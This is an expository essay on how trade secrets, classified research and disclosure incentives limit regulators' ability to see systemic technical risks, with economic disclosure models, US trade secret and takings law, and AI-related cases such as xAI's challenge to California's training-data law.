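# How secrecy limits regulators' view of systemic technical risk

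## What a regulator needs to know about a systemic risk

Regulators judge the safety of technologies that other people build and run. A regulator here means a public body with legal responsibility for a risk, such as a central bank that supervises lenders or an aviation authority that certifies aircraft. Firms hold most of the facts a regulator needs, other parts of government hold some, and both often have legal grounds for keeping them confidential. This secrecy can plausibly hide dangers that extend beyond any single company, and people often complain that it does. But a regulator might also miss such dangers for other reasons, and an invented case helps to tell the reasons apart.

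Suppose five trading firms each hold 8% of a market, and all five would lose money if the price fell. Firms must report any holding of 10% or more, so none of the five reports, and the regulator has no record that together they hold 40%. Suppose also that they run similar risk software, which sells automatically once losses pass a certain point. A price fall that triggers the software at all five firms would put 40% of the market on sale at once, rather than the 8% a single firm would sell. That would push the price down further and spread losses to firms that never took the position.

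A systemic technical risk is the chance that a technology's failure spreads beyond the firm that runs it, because the firm is large, because it is connected to others, or because many firms share the same flaw. A regulator could correctly measure each firm's own risk of failure and still miss the danger the firms pose together.

Real regulators worry about the same pattern. *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009), which the International Monetary Fund, the Bank for International Settlements and the Financial Stability Board prepared for the G20 governments after the financial crisis, describes clusters of institutions that are "individually small but collectively significant" because they fall into distress together. According to the guidance, nobody inside the firms corrects this because each institution has an incentive to manage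 its own balance of risk and return, but much less incentive to manage how its choices affect everyone else. The guidance also cautions against drawing sharp lines between systemic and non-systemic parts of a market and against using criteria so specific that firms can game them, and the 10% rule has both faults.

Economists have disagreed about what systemic risk is and even whether it exists, according to *Systemic Risk And The Long-Term Capital Management Rescue*, a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress on a hedge fund that nearly failed in 1998. The collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers ten years later made it harder to doubt that systemic risk exists, at least in finance.

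### The facts

The easiest fact to collect is size, meaning how much of a market, service or fleet depends on one firm or product. But size is also the least informative fact on its own, as the five firms show.

Connections between banks are harder to assess. Two banks may each have $10 million in loans to other banks, even though one has lent to a sound bank and the other to a bank about to fail. *Systemic Risk in Financial Networks* (2020), a survey of the research, makes the general point that a measure built from each bank's own balance sheet leaves out the identities of its counterparties, and that a regulator cannot tell which banks are at risk of insolvency without them.

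A regulator also has to know which components many firms share and whether anything could replace them. Fedwire, the payment system of the US Federal Reserve, carried more than 54 million transfers worth over $283 trillion in the first quarter of 2026, according to *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* (Mueller, 2026). Private alternatives lack the capacity to take over all of that traffic. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) suggests that a few foundation models, the general-purpose AI models on which other companies build their products, could similarly come to direct business processes across much of an industry.

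A regulator also needs to know a system's failure modes, the particular ways it can go wrong. When Firestone tyres began to blow out on American roads, the car-safety regulator had to work out how far heat, underinflation, the tyres' design or manufacture, or the vehicle itself was to blame. *Seeking Truth for Power* (Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson, 2004) uses the case to show that a regulator needs to know the causes of accidents as well as their number, because it cannot choose a remedy without knowing the causes.

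Finally, a regulator needs to know what safeguards are in place. A robust settlement system, or a rehearsed procedure for winding up a failed bank, can contain a failure that would otherwise spread, so the danger a firm poses depends on its setting. It also changes over time. The IMF, BIS and FSB note that in a weak economy even the failure of a fairly unimportant firm can set off a general loss of confidence. Accurate information from two years ago may therefore be of little use.

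### Five routes to the facts

Reports from firms are the cheapest way for a regulator to get information, but they have well-known limits. Coglianese and colleagues point out that a US agency can demand only what Congress has authorised, that it must know what to ask for, and that firms can resist or evade the demand. When firms do comply, they rarely supply more than what was requested. This matters most with an unfamiliar technology, when the regulator does not yet know what to ask.

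**Inspection** lets officials see for themselves and follow up on what they find. Aviation regulators may carry out sweeping inspections of new aircraft technologies, as Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) note in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a proposal for how AI companies should report risks. But inspectors have to look in the right place. *The Intrafirm Complexity of Systemically Important Financial Institutions* (2015) notes that senior managers at JPMorgan Chase, after a large trading loss, and at Barclays, after a fine for its part in rigging a benchmark interest rate, denied knowing of the lapses at their banks. Whether or not the denials were true, an inspector who questions a large firm's senior managers may not learn the facts from them.

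A regulator can also run **its own tests**, if it has the object and the skill to test it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had both when its head, David Kessler, wanted to know whether cigarette makers were adding nicotine. Coglianese and colleagues recount that the agency's chemists tested tobacco, paper and filters hundreds of times, then spent weeks looking for particles that might have carried extra nicotine, and found nothing useful.

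A regulator sometimes cannot get access to the technology it needs to examine. In April 2026 the Fed and the US Treasury summoned the heads of the largest American banks to warn them about Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that its developer, Anthropic, described as exceptionally good at finding security flaws in software. The Treasury wanted access so that it could look for vulnerabilities itself, according to Semafor's *US Treasury seeks access to Anthropic's Mythos model*. *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026) reports that the Fed went without access for at least three months after the warning. By May about 40 organisations had access, including JPMorgan Chase, and Anthropic had agreed to a White House request not to distribute the model more widely, according to The Irish Times's *Anthropic to brief global financial watchdog on cyber flaws exposed by Mythos* (2026).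 JPMorgan Chase could therefore test the model before the Fed, its supervisor, and both the government and Anthropic influenced who got access.

**Incidents** reveal problems that nobody chose to report, but usually after the harm has happened. Near misses would give earlier warning if anyone recorded them. Kolt and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 2,000 reports, covered tangible harms from systems already in use but not near misses.

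The last route is **insiders**, meaning employees, suppliers, customers and rival firms. Kessler learned far more from people inside the tobacco industry than from his laboratory. According to Mueller, banks told the Treasury that advanced AI models could leave the payment system exposed. After a warning from Amazon, which had access to Mythos, the US government imposed export controls on the model, but Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reported the objection that the order could discourage AI companies from being open with the government in future.

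### Three kinds of secrecy

An information barrier is a rule or practice that keeps a regulator from learning risk-relevant facts that someone else knows. Critics commonly call three practices information barriers. Each hides something from someone, but a practice that hides facts only from competitors is not an information barrier in this sense.

Proprietary methods are the most familiar kind of secret. A trade secret is commercially valuable information that the law protects because its holder keeps it secret, chiefly from competitors. The public cannot see it either, but the regulator sometimes can. A firm can give a public body a formula or a trading position as confidential business information, on condition that the body does not publish it. The regulator then has the information, although outsiders cannot use it to check the regulator's judgement. Secrecy keeps information from the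 regulator where the firm may refuse to hand it over, or where legislators have not required disclosure because the firm wanted confidentiality.

Classified research works differently because the state or one of its contractors usually holds the information. The government restricts access, on national security grounds, to people who have clearance and need to know. This keeps the information from foreign governments and the public, but it can also keep it from a domestic regulator if the regulator's staff lack clearance or the agency in charge does not accept that they need to know. One part of a government may then understand a hazard while the part legally responsible for it has heard nothing about it.

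A company or university that wants a patent withholds its results until it has filed an application, because publishing earlier can forfeit the patent in many countries. The delay is meant to keep the results from competitors and other scientists, but it also keeps them from a regulator that relies on the published literature. Seeking a patent does not itself prevent the company or university from warning the regulator privately. The secrecy is also temporary, because a patent grants a period of exclusivity in return for disclosure. However, the disclosure has to explain how the invention works, and may leave out much of what the laboratory learned about its dangers.

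### Withheld, unknown, not passed on, not understood

Small changes to the five-firm case produce four conditions that look the same from outside, because the regulator misses the joint danger in all of them.

If the reporting threshold were lowered to 5% and each firm disguised its 8% holding as two unrelated holdings of 4%, the firms would be withholding a fact. The natural response would be stronger powers to compel disclosure, with penalties for evasion.

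In the original version, nobody concealed anything. Each firm knew its own 8%, but the law did not require firms to report it and nobody had added the figures together, so nobody knew the total was 40%. Firms may also fail to recognize their own risks. The official inquiry into the 1998 hedge fund crisis concluded that firms may often underestimate the risks of their own positions, as the Congressional Research Service reports, and a firm cannot disclose a danger it has not noticed. Sometimes the ignorance is deliberate. Coglianese and colleagues observe that firms have reason not to investigate where the answer might force them to make costly changes, and a firm that avoids investigating has no findings to keep secret.

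Suppose the reporting threshold is 5% and all five firms report honestly, three to a securities regulator and two to a banking regulator. One agency sees 24% and the other 16%. The government has every fact it needs, but its agencies fail to combine them. Specialisation makes this failure more likely. Kolt and colleagues suggest that agencies for cybersecurity and for biosecurity might each receive the AI reports in their own field. The reports would then reach people who can understand them, but neither agency would be responsible for assessing the combined risk.

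Finally, one office might receive all five reports, and its staff might add up the holdings without realising that the firms' software will sell at the same moment. More disclosure would not help staff who already have the information but do not understand it, and it might make the relevant page harder to find. For this reason, Kolt and colleagues list technical competence among the qualities a government body must have before it receives such reports, and they expect governments to need considerable time and talent to acquire it.

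### The argument against secrecy

Set out in full, the claim that secrecy blinds regulators has four premises:

1. Those who create the risk hold the facts that determine it.
2. Secrecy keeps those facts from the regulator, and not only from competitors.
3. The regulator has no adequate substitute for them.
4. With the facts, the regulator would have recognised the risk.

Therefore secrecy prevents the regulator from assessing the risk.

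All four conditions must hold in the same case. If any one doesn't, secrecy may still have slowed the regulator or made its work more expensive, but secrecy alone did not hide the risk.

The claim that the creators of a risk hold the facts about it has good support. Coglianese and colleagues treat it as generally accepted that tobacco companies knew about the dangers of cigarettes, and chemical firms about those of vinyl chloride, decades before government did or could have. But most such examples concern one product's effects on the people exposed to it, and a systemic risk may depend on facts that no single firm has. The claim fails where the firms were ignorant too, and it is at least doubtful where the decisive fact existed only as a sum across several firms' records. A defender could reply that the five firms together held every part of the 40%. That is true, but even without secrecy,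 someone would still have had to collect the parts and add them.

The argument most often moves too fast when it assumes that information kept from competitors is also kept from the regulator. In *Privacy-Preserving Methods for Sharing Financial Risk Exposures*, Abbe, Khandani and Lo (2011) make this link directly, saying that the financial industry relies on trade secrecy, which can obscure critical exposures from regulators as well as the public. Yet they also report that before 2010 no rule required even Lehman Brothers or the insurer AIG to report its leverage, counterparty exposures and other critical data to any regulatory agency. The lack of a reporting duty explains what regulators couldn't see at least as well as secrecy does. The two explanations may be connected, since the paper adds that governments were cautious about disclosure because forcing firms to publish proprietary methods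 would discourage innovation. The premise that secrecy kept a regulator from seeing a risk is refuted in a given case if the regulator already had the facts, or had the power to demand them and never did.

A regulator had a substitute for the secret information if other routes could have supplied it in time and without excessive burden. The nicotine episode provides evidence on both sides. The FDA's failed tests suggest that a regulator cannot easily reproduce what an industry knows, but Kessler's sources show that a determined official could get much of that knowledge without the companies' consent. Evidence that independent researchers, accident records or an informant had supplied the substance of the secret before the harm occurred would disprove the premise that no substitute existed.

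The last premise is a claim about what would have happened, so nobody can observe it directly. The nearest evidence comes from cases in which a regulator did have the facts. If it misread them, or filed them and saw nothing alarming, then secrecy was not what kept it from recognising the risk. A risk can also persist after a regulator recognises it. By Mueller's account, the Fed and the Treasury have worked with banks for years on other ways to move money if Fedwire fails, but the dependence on Fedwire remains. Officials there plainly recognised the risk, so its persistence is not evidence against the premise.

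## Why firms that know of a risk may stay silent

In the simplest economic model of disclosure, firms volunteer what they know about their own risks, and even the most dangerous firm cannot conceal its risks. If real firms behaved this way, regulators would have little need for inspectors or informants. The model depends on several assumptions, and dropping each one gives a different reason for firms to stay silent.

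### The unravelling argument

Suppose five firms run the same kind of plant, and their true safety scores, from 0 to 100, are 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10. Each firm knows its own score. The regulator knows the five scores but not which firm has which, and it inspects a firm less often the safer it believes the firm to be. If all five stay silent, the regulator treats each of them as average, at 50, so the firm at 90 does better by proving its score. The remaining four average 40, so the firm at 70 proves its score too. The last three average 30, so the firm at 50 does the same, and the firm at 30 follows to separate itself from the firm at 10. The regulator can then infer that the one firm still silent has a score of 10.

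Economists use the term "unravelling" for the process by which buyers' suspicion of silence pushes sellers to disclose what they know. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, made the argument using a seller with a box of apples. If the seller says that the box holds at least six apples, a sensible buyer concludes that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". If the seller says nothing, the buyer concludes that the box is empty. Paul Milgrom reached the same result through game theory in the same year. Grossman's seller is a monopolist, so the result requires only a suspicious buyer and does not depend on competition.

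The argument needs all of these assumptions:

- The firm knows how safe it is, and the regulator knows that it knows.
- The firm can prove what it says, and the regulator can check the proof for free.
- The firm cannot lie, although it may be vague or say nothing.
- Disclosure costs the firm nothing, either in preparation or in what competitors learn.
- The regulator knows the range of possible scores and assumes the worst score consistent with the firm's statement, and the firm expects it to.
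- The firm gains from looking safer, and knows what the regulator counts as safe.

The assumption that firms will not lie depends on the law. In *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, the result holds only if antifraud statutes are strong enough to keep sellers truthful. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, expect that AI companies might have considerable leeway to manipulate what they share with government, much as financial firms tend to game stress tests. The result also assumes that a firm knows what its audience wants. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) concerns firms that do not know. For instance, a company might be unsure whether a regulator would read a long list of faults found in testing as a sign of danger or of careful testing.

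### When disclosure has a cost

To prove that a plant is safe, a firm may have to reveal how the plant works, and competitors can use that information. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* defines proprietary information as information whose disclosure reduces the present value of the firm's cash flows. In the Stanford lecture notes *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, Smith credits Boyan Jovanovic (1982) and Robert Verrecchia (1983) with early models in which a fixed cost of disclosure stops the unravelling partway.

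Suppose now that there are many firms, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. A firm values its rating at one unit per point, and disclosure costs c units. A firm with score q that discloses ends up with q − c. A silent firm gets the average score of all silent firms, and if every firm below a threshold q* is silent, that average is q*/2. The firm exactly at the threshold is indifferent between the two, so:

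q* − c = q*/2, and therefore q* = 2c.

With c = 20, the threshold is 40. A firm at 60 keeps 40 units if it discloses and gets only 20 if it doesn't. A firm at 39 would keep 19 by disclosing, so it stays silent and the regulator rates it at 20. This rating is right on average, because the silent firms average 20, but the regulator cannot tell the firm at 39 from a firm at 2. Once the cost reaches 50, even the safest firm gains nothing by disclosing, so no firm does.

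*Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) reports a later result of Verrecchia's that the threshold for disclosure falls as a firm's information becomes more precise, because withholding precise information harms the firm more. By this reasoning, a good standard test could lead firms to disclose more without any new law.

Treating the cost of disclosure as fixed is a considerable simplification, since the firms with the best safety methods may have the most valuable secrets. Verrecchia, Kim and Taylor (2020), in *Voluntary Disclosure when Private Information and Proprietary Costs are Jointly Determined*, instead let the cost rise with the gap between what the firm knows and what outsiders know. Smith also describes a model in which good news provokes someone else, such as a competitor, to act against the firm. In some outcomes of that model, the firm discloses only middling results. The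 best firms could then stay silent as well as the worst, and a regulator that assumed that every silent firm had bad results would misjudge some of them.

### Firms that have not measured

Ronald Dye's 1985 model, which Smith also describes, makes disclosure free but drops the assumption that every firm knows its own score. Some firms have no results and cannot prove it.

If 900 firms have safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and 100 of them have never measured their safety, those 100 average 50. Of the 800 that have measured it, 200 score below 25, and they average 12.5. If these 200 say nothing, the silent group contains 300 firms with an average of 25, so a firm that knows it scores below 25 gains by staying silent. If 400 of the 900 had never measured their safety, the same calculation would raise the threshold to 40. When more firms don't know their own scores, firms with a wider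 range of low scores can gain by staying silent.

In Dye's model, knowing about a risk does a firm no harm, because a firm with a bad result can keep quiet and look like one that never tested. The incentive not to test comes from consequences that the model leaves out. Tests cost money and leave records that a court may later demand, and a firm that knows of a danger may acquire a legal duty to report or repair it. If these consequences are serious enough, a firm that suspects bad news does better not to test, and a regulator that then compels disclosure will get no test results. Coglianese and colleagues observed the same reluctance to test among firms that might have to make costly changes.

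### What honest disclosure can leave out

Each firm in these models discloses a fact about itself, so unravelling cannot reveal a total that no firm knows, such as the five trading firms' joint 40%. Hadfield and Koh raise a similar problem with AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. If many companies use copies of the same agent, its mistakes may coincide instead of cancelling out, and a company would not reveal this by accurately reporting its own agent's error rate. Where the missing fact is a total, cryptographic methods can sometimes compute it without exposing each firm's share.

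Disclosed information can also be too complex for anyone to evaluate. Arora, Barak and colleagues (2012), in *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products*, studied derivatives, contracts whose payout here depends on a pool of loans. Some of the loans are "lemons", the economists' term for goods that the seller knows to be bad. The construction runs as follows, with a pool of 400 loans as an illustration:

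1. A bank holds loans in many classes, sorted by such things as location and the borrower's credit score. Every loan in a lemon class will default, and every other loan has an even chance of defaulting. The bank knows which classes are lemons, while buyers know only roughly how many there might be.
2. The bank sells many products, each with its own pool of loans from different classes. A product pays a fixed sum unless defaults in its pool pass a limit, in which case it pays nothing. In a pool of 400 with no lemons, about 200 loans default, and a limit of 230 leaves a comfortable margin.
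3. If the bank assigns loans to pools at random, the lemons spread thinly and the margin absorbs them.
4. The bank instead chooses some of the products and puts extra lemons in their pools. Sixty lemons in a pool of 400 raise the expected number of defaults to 230, so the product fails nearly half the time instead of about once in a thousand.
5. Buyers can see which loans are in which pool. But to find the trap, they must look for some group of classes that appears too often in some group of products, and the number of possible groups grows exponentially.

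Computer scientists believe no practical algorithm can solve this search problem, although nobody has proved it. If they are right, regulators could miss the trap even if every transaction were public, and in some versions of the model nobody could prove the tampering even after the losses. Arora and colleagues call their results a first step, based on a simple model, and think different contract designs could resist this kind of tampering.

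In this example, however, the bank has a secret, the list of lemon classes, and a regulator with that list could count the lemons in each pool. The result is a good reason to doubt that outsiders can work out a product's risk from its published structure. It is a weaker reason to doubt that a regulator could do so, if the regulator has the power to demand the bank's own assessment of its loans and knows to ask for it.

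### What a regulator could do

The cheapest remedy may be to lower the cost of disclosure, c. If a regulator can keep a firm's secret from competitors, and c falls from 20 to 5 as a result, the threshold falls from 40 to 10. How far firms can rely on a regulator's promise of confidentiality depends on trade secret law.

A mandate would also reveal the firms below 10. Grossman doubted the value of mandates, at least where disclosure is free, because firms would then disclose anyway. He also warned that under a broad duty, firms fearing lawsuits disclose so much that the important facts become hard to find. But he accepted that a broad duty can help a buyer who has no idea what to ask, such as someone buying a house with many possible defects. A regulator facing an unfamiliar technology is often in that position. Grossman also asked readers to treat his policy conclusion with "extreme caution"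 where disclosure is costly, so his scepticism applies least when firms would have to reveal secrets.

Penalising silence has a similar effect to lowering the cost of disclosure. If the penalty is k units, the threshold becomes 2(c − k), so with c = 20 a penalty of 10 halves the threshold to 20, and a penalty of 20 makes every firm disclose. In Dye's setting, though, the penalty also falls on firms with nothing to report. A regulator could penalise only the firms that knew of a danger, but it would then have to prove what they knew, and firms would have another reason not to find out.

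Regulators can also offer a menu of contracts and learn about each firm's risk from its choice. Suppose a firm may either post a $100 million bond, which it loses after a serious accident, or accept inspections that cost it $4 million. A firm with a 1% chance of an accident expects to lose $1 million on the bond and chooses it. A firm with a 10% chance expects to lose $10 million and chooses the inspections. The regulator learns which firm is riskier without either firm revealing how its plant works. Grossman's warranties work similarly, since a seller who cannot prove that a product is reliable can still promise to pay if it breaks. These methods require that the firm know its own risk and be able to pay. A systemic failure may cost far more than the responsible firm owns, and a firm that would be bankrupt anyway has little reason to fear losing a bond.

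Independent sources, such as outside researchers, make regulators less dependent on what firms choose to say, but they may also change what firms say. *Voluntary disclosures and information production by analysts* (Langberg and Sivaramakrishnan, 2008) models a manager whose statements are checked by outside analysts. The manager volunteers bad news only when it is precise enough, but volunteers good news that is less precise, and the analysts examine the good news more closely. If safety reporting works the same way, regulators would tend not to hear vague early warnings, which may be the only warnings anyone has about a new technology.

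One objection to mandates is that they discourage firms from testing. In the example with 100 unmeasured firms, a firm that has not tested gets a rating of 25. If it tests, it has a three-in-four chance of scoring above 25, and those scores average 62.5. Otherwise, it can stay silent and keep the 25. Its expected rating is therefore about 53, which gives it a strong incentive to test. Under a mandate to report every result, silence means only that a firm has not tested, so the regulator rates silent firms at 50. The expected rating for a firm that tests is also 50, so the firm would pay for the test without raising its expected rating.

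Firms may avoid tests that could lower their rating, but they also test to keep their products working. A regulator can require firms to run the tests as well as report the results, or give untested firms a low rating. To do either, the regulator must know which tests matter.

### Applying the models to an industry

The costs and proportions in these examples are invented, and outsiders can rarely observe the real ones. No firm reports a score below 40 either when disclosure costs 20 or when it is free and 400 of the 900 firms have never measured their safety. Someone who sees only the reports cannot tell which explanation is right, yet confidential reporting would help in the first case and compulsory testing in the second. Firms hiding bad results also have a reason to say that they are protecting secrets.

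Smith suggests that when managers clearly have the information, as when US companies redact contracts they must file with the securities regulator, they are more likely to stay silent because disclosure would harm the company. Ignorance is a more plausible explanation in drug development, where trial results arrive at unpredictable times and a successful company gains a monopoly, so it has less to fear from competitors.

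Managers also disclose bad news more often than these models can explain, according to research on company forecasts that Smith cites. In the models, managers care only about the immediate reaction, but real managers may also want a reputation for candour or fear being sued if the news comes out late.

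## Trade secrets and confidential business information

Disclosing information to a regulator harms a firm less if the regulator can keep it from competitors. Much of that harm depends on trade secret law, which helps determine what a firm may withhold, what an official may repeat, and what a government owes a firm whose secret it publishes. The law protects firms much more strongly against publication than against a regulator's request for information.

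### What counts as a trade secret

Under the main US federal statute, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information is a trade secret if it meets four conditions:

- It is business, financial, scientific or technical information, of almost any kind.
- The owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret.
- People who could profit from it do not generally know it, and cannot readily find it out by proper means.
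- It has actual or potential economic value because they do not know it.

The EU's Trade Secrets Directive, also from 2016, has nearly the same test. The information must not be generally known or readily accessible to people who normally deal with that kind of information, it must have commercial value because it is secret, and whoever lawfully controls it must have taken reasonable steps to protect it. The two systems differ more in the kind of right they create. *Into Uncharted Waters* (Kilic, 2024) explains that US law treats trade secrets as intellectual property, while EU law gives their holders no exclusive right of that sort. American negotiators tried to get the 1995 world trade rules to recognise trade secrets as property, but the final text refers only to "undisclosed information".

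Neither definition requires an invention. In *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, Hattingh (2025) writes that an AI company could claim training data, research ideas and knowledge of what does not work as trade secrets, and that even the fact that it is pursuing a particular capability might qualify.

A battery maker might find that its cells catch fire above a certain charging rate and tell only staff who have signed confidentiality agreements. The finding may well be a trade secret because a rival could use it to skip months of testing, even though it is the information a fire-safety regulator would most want from the firm. If every battery maker already knows the limit, it is not a trade secret, even if the public does not know it. The firm's trade secret claim is also weaker if rivals could not use the finding and the firm only fears losing customers.

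Firms rarely have to prove in advance that information is a trade secret. Hattingh points out that a court often decides this only after a dispute, and that until then a firm has an incentive to treat every arguable case as a secret.

### Refusing, publishing and sharing

A firm usually may not refuse a regulator's demand for information on grounds of trade secrecy alone. Trade secret law mainly lets a firm sue people who obtain or use its information improperly. The US statute does not prohibit otherwise lawful activity by government bodies, and the EU directive leaves in place any rule that requires firms to give information to public authorities. The US statute also protects an employee who reveals a secret to an official in confidence to report a suspected violation of law. A firm that successfully refuses a regulator normally has another legal ground, such as a statute that does not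 authorise the demand or that exempts trade secrets from it.

Anyone may request records from a US federal agency under the Freedom of Information Act, but the Act's fourth exemption lets the agency withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information. In 2019 the Supreme Court made the exemption easier to use by rejecting the lower courts' test of whether release would cause substantial competitive harm. It held that information is confidential if the firm customarily keeps it private, at least where the government has given an assurance of privacy.

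The exemption allows an agency to withhold information but does not require it to. A separate criminal law, the Trade Secrets Act, prohibits federal officials from revealing such information without legal authority. Violators face a fine, up to a year in prison and dismissal. Congress can authorize publication by passing a law.

Whether a regulator may share confidential information with other agencies or outside experts depends on the statute under which it collected the information. An agency can sometimes hire an outside expert as a contractor and bind that person to secrecy, but a rule written to prevent publication may also prevent one agency from sharing information with another. If such a rule had bound the two agencies that each received some of the five trading firms' reports, nobody could lawfully have added up the firms' holdings.

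A regulator can receive trade secrets without publishing them, as an Oregon law on drug prices shows. The law requires manufacturers to report costs, profits and the reasons for large price increases to a state agency, which publishes the reports but leaves out trade secrets unless the public interest requires their disclosure. By May 2020 manufacturers had made 4,865 trade secret claims in 1,112 reports, according to *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), a decision on the law by the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit. The manufacturers' trade association, citing the agency's annual report, told the court that the number had passed 10,500 by the end of 2023. The agency had not published any of the claimed secrets, though it had received the reports containing them.

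### The constitutional argument against publication

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. A firm that objects to forced publication can argue as follows:

1. A trade secret is private property.
2. The firm reasonably expected the information to stay secret when it invested in it or handed it over.
3. Publication destroys the value of the secret.

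Therefore the government has taken the firm's property and owes compensation.

The Supreme Court accepted the first premise in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). To sell its pesticides, Monsanto had to register them with the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which required health, safety and environmental data. Congress changed the secrecy rules twice, and the Court reached a different result for data submitted between the two changes.

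| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the statute provided | Could publication be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before the 1972 amendments | Nothing about disclosure | No, because nobody had promised secrecy |
| Between the 1972 and 1978 amendments | The EPA could not publish data that the firm had marked as a trade secret | Yes, because the statute gave an explicit assurance |
| After the 1978 amendments | The EPA could publish health, safety and environmental data, even if secret | No, because the firm knew the terms when it applied |

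The second premise therefore decided the case. The Court reasoned that after 1978 Monsanto submitted its data voluntarily, in exchange for the right to sell. Even for the middle period, Monsanto's remedy was money rather than a ban on publication. Musser (2026) notes in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that the Court also approved a system that sent dissatisfied firms to arbitration first over the value of their data.

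*Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002) is a more favourable precedent for firms. A Massachusetts law required cigarette makers to report their ingredients to the state, which could publish them where this could reduce risks to public health. A federal appeals court struck the law down. Hattingh explains that although the state had not promised to keep the ingredients secret, the court thought the companies' expectation of secrecy was reasonable because American law had traditionally let them keep this information secret.

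The two judges in the majority disagreed about why the law was invalid, according to Musser. This makes the decision less solid than its result suggests. One thought that publishing a secret formula destroys the property completely and is therefore a taking, whatever the government's reasons. The other thought this rule applied only to land and used the more flexible test from *Penn Central* (1978), which considers the owner's expectations, the economic loss and the character of the government's action. Musser knows of no other case in which a court has invalidated a whole statute for taking trade secrets.

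The drug manufacturers made a similar argument against Oregon and lost. The Ninth Circuit applied the *Penn Central* test and doubted that the companies could expect absolute secrecy, because they work in a heavily regulated industry and Oregon's trade secret law had contained a public-interest exception since 1987. The court also doubted that publication must destroy a secret's whole value. If the secret is a compilation of data, for instance, the state might publish one part and leave the rest valuable.

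The Ninth Circuit also reasoned that manufacturers who valued their secrets more than the Oregon market could sell their drugs elsewhere. The manufacturers called that choice illusory, and the court conceded that their objection had some support in a 2015 Supreme Court decision, which held that raisin growers did not voluntarily give up part of their crop merely by choosing to sell the rest. But the court thought medicines were more comparable to pesticides than to raisins.

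PhRMA (2026), the drug manufacturers' trade association, says in its petition to the Supreme Court that under this ruling a drug company can never bring a takings claim over its secrets. That overstates the ruling, because the court that issued it rejected only the claim that every possible publication would be a taking, and said that expectations of secrecy would vary with the secret and the public interest at stake. But PhRMA does identify a real problem. If a state can defeat any expectation of secrecy by announcing in advance that it may publish, the second premise protects firms only against governments that break promises. The Supreme Court has not said whether it will hear the case, but it asked for the federal government's view in June 2026 (Moreno, 2026, *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*).

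### xAI's challenge to California

The same argument now arises over AI. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI systems to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, their approximate size, and whether they contain personal information or copyrighted work. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to systems released since 2022, and has no exemption for trade secrets.

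Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued in December 2025 over a California law on sharing AI training data. It claimed that the law would "eviscerate" trade secret protection, according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026). It also argued that the law was too vague and unconstitutionally compelled it to speak.

The takings claim depends on whether the required summary contains a secret. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, gives the example of a developer that has invented a better way to filter its data and could say that it filters the data without revealing the method. To show that the law takes its property outright, xAI would need to show that the summary itself reveals a secret. Hattingh thinks clues or a partial revelation would not be enough.

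On appeal, xAI replied that rivals could learn from even a partial account of its sources which data to collect (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). This is plausible where a developer has found an unusual source, because the source's name may be the whole secret. It is much less plausible where the developer would be disclosing that a model was trained on public web pages.

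On 4 March 2026, federal judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's training data disclosure law while xAI's case against it continued. He accepted that training datasets could in principle be trade secrets but found xAI's account of its own too general and abstract, according to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* (2026). MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes him as writing that the company had shown "a distinct possibility" of winning, which is less than the likelihood of success required to suspend the law.

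The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026. Atkins (2026) reports in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* that the judges seemed sceptical of the company's case and cited the court's recent decisions on drug prices and climate disclosures. One judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. Popular AI had found no decision as of 28 November. The appeal concerns only temporary relief. The proceedings before Bernal are on hold, and developers must still publish their summaries.

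Whichever side wins, the case will reveal little about risks that developers share. If several companies trained on the same corrupted dataset, their models might all have the same flaw. But OpenAI's published summary describes its data in broad groups, such as public material, data from partners, information from users and synthetic data. A reader could not tell from such descriptions whether two developers had used the same dataset. The law might be constitutional because the summaries reveal so little.

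Constitutional limits on compelled speech are a separate obstacle to forced publication, and they may matter more for systemic risk. On 9 November 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled on California's climate disclosure laws. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026) reports that companies must still disclose emissions from their own operations and purchased energy. But the court found it likely unconstitutional to make them report their suppliers' and customers' emissions, or publish their own assessments of climate-related financial risk, which call for prediction and subjective judgement. To understand a systemic risk, a regulator also needs to know how firms are connected and what might go wrong in future. On this reasoning, a state could more safely require a firm to publish facts about itself than information about those connections or future risks.

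### Reporting in confidence

The takings argument is much weaker when a firm reports to a regulator that keeps the information secret. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court explained that an owner loses a trade secret by revealing it to people who have no duty to protect it. Officials who face prison for leaking have such a duty, so the firm keeps its advantage over competitors and the argument's third premise fails. Hattingh is mostly critical of xAI's case but accepts that disclosure to regulators might serve some of the public interest behind AB 2013.

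A leak or a cyberattack can still expose a trade secret reported in confidence, and the regulator cannot then restore its value. Confidentiality also does not clearly answer the objection to compelled speech, because the partly dissenting judge in the Oregon case argued that the content of a report matters, not whether it goes to a consumer or a government.

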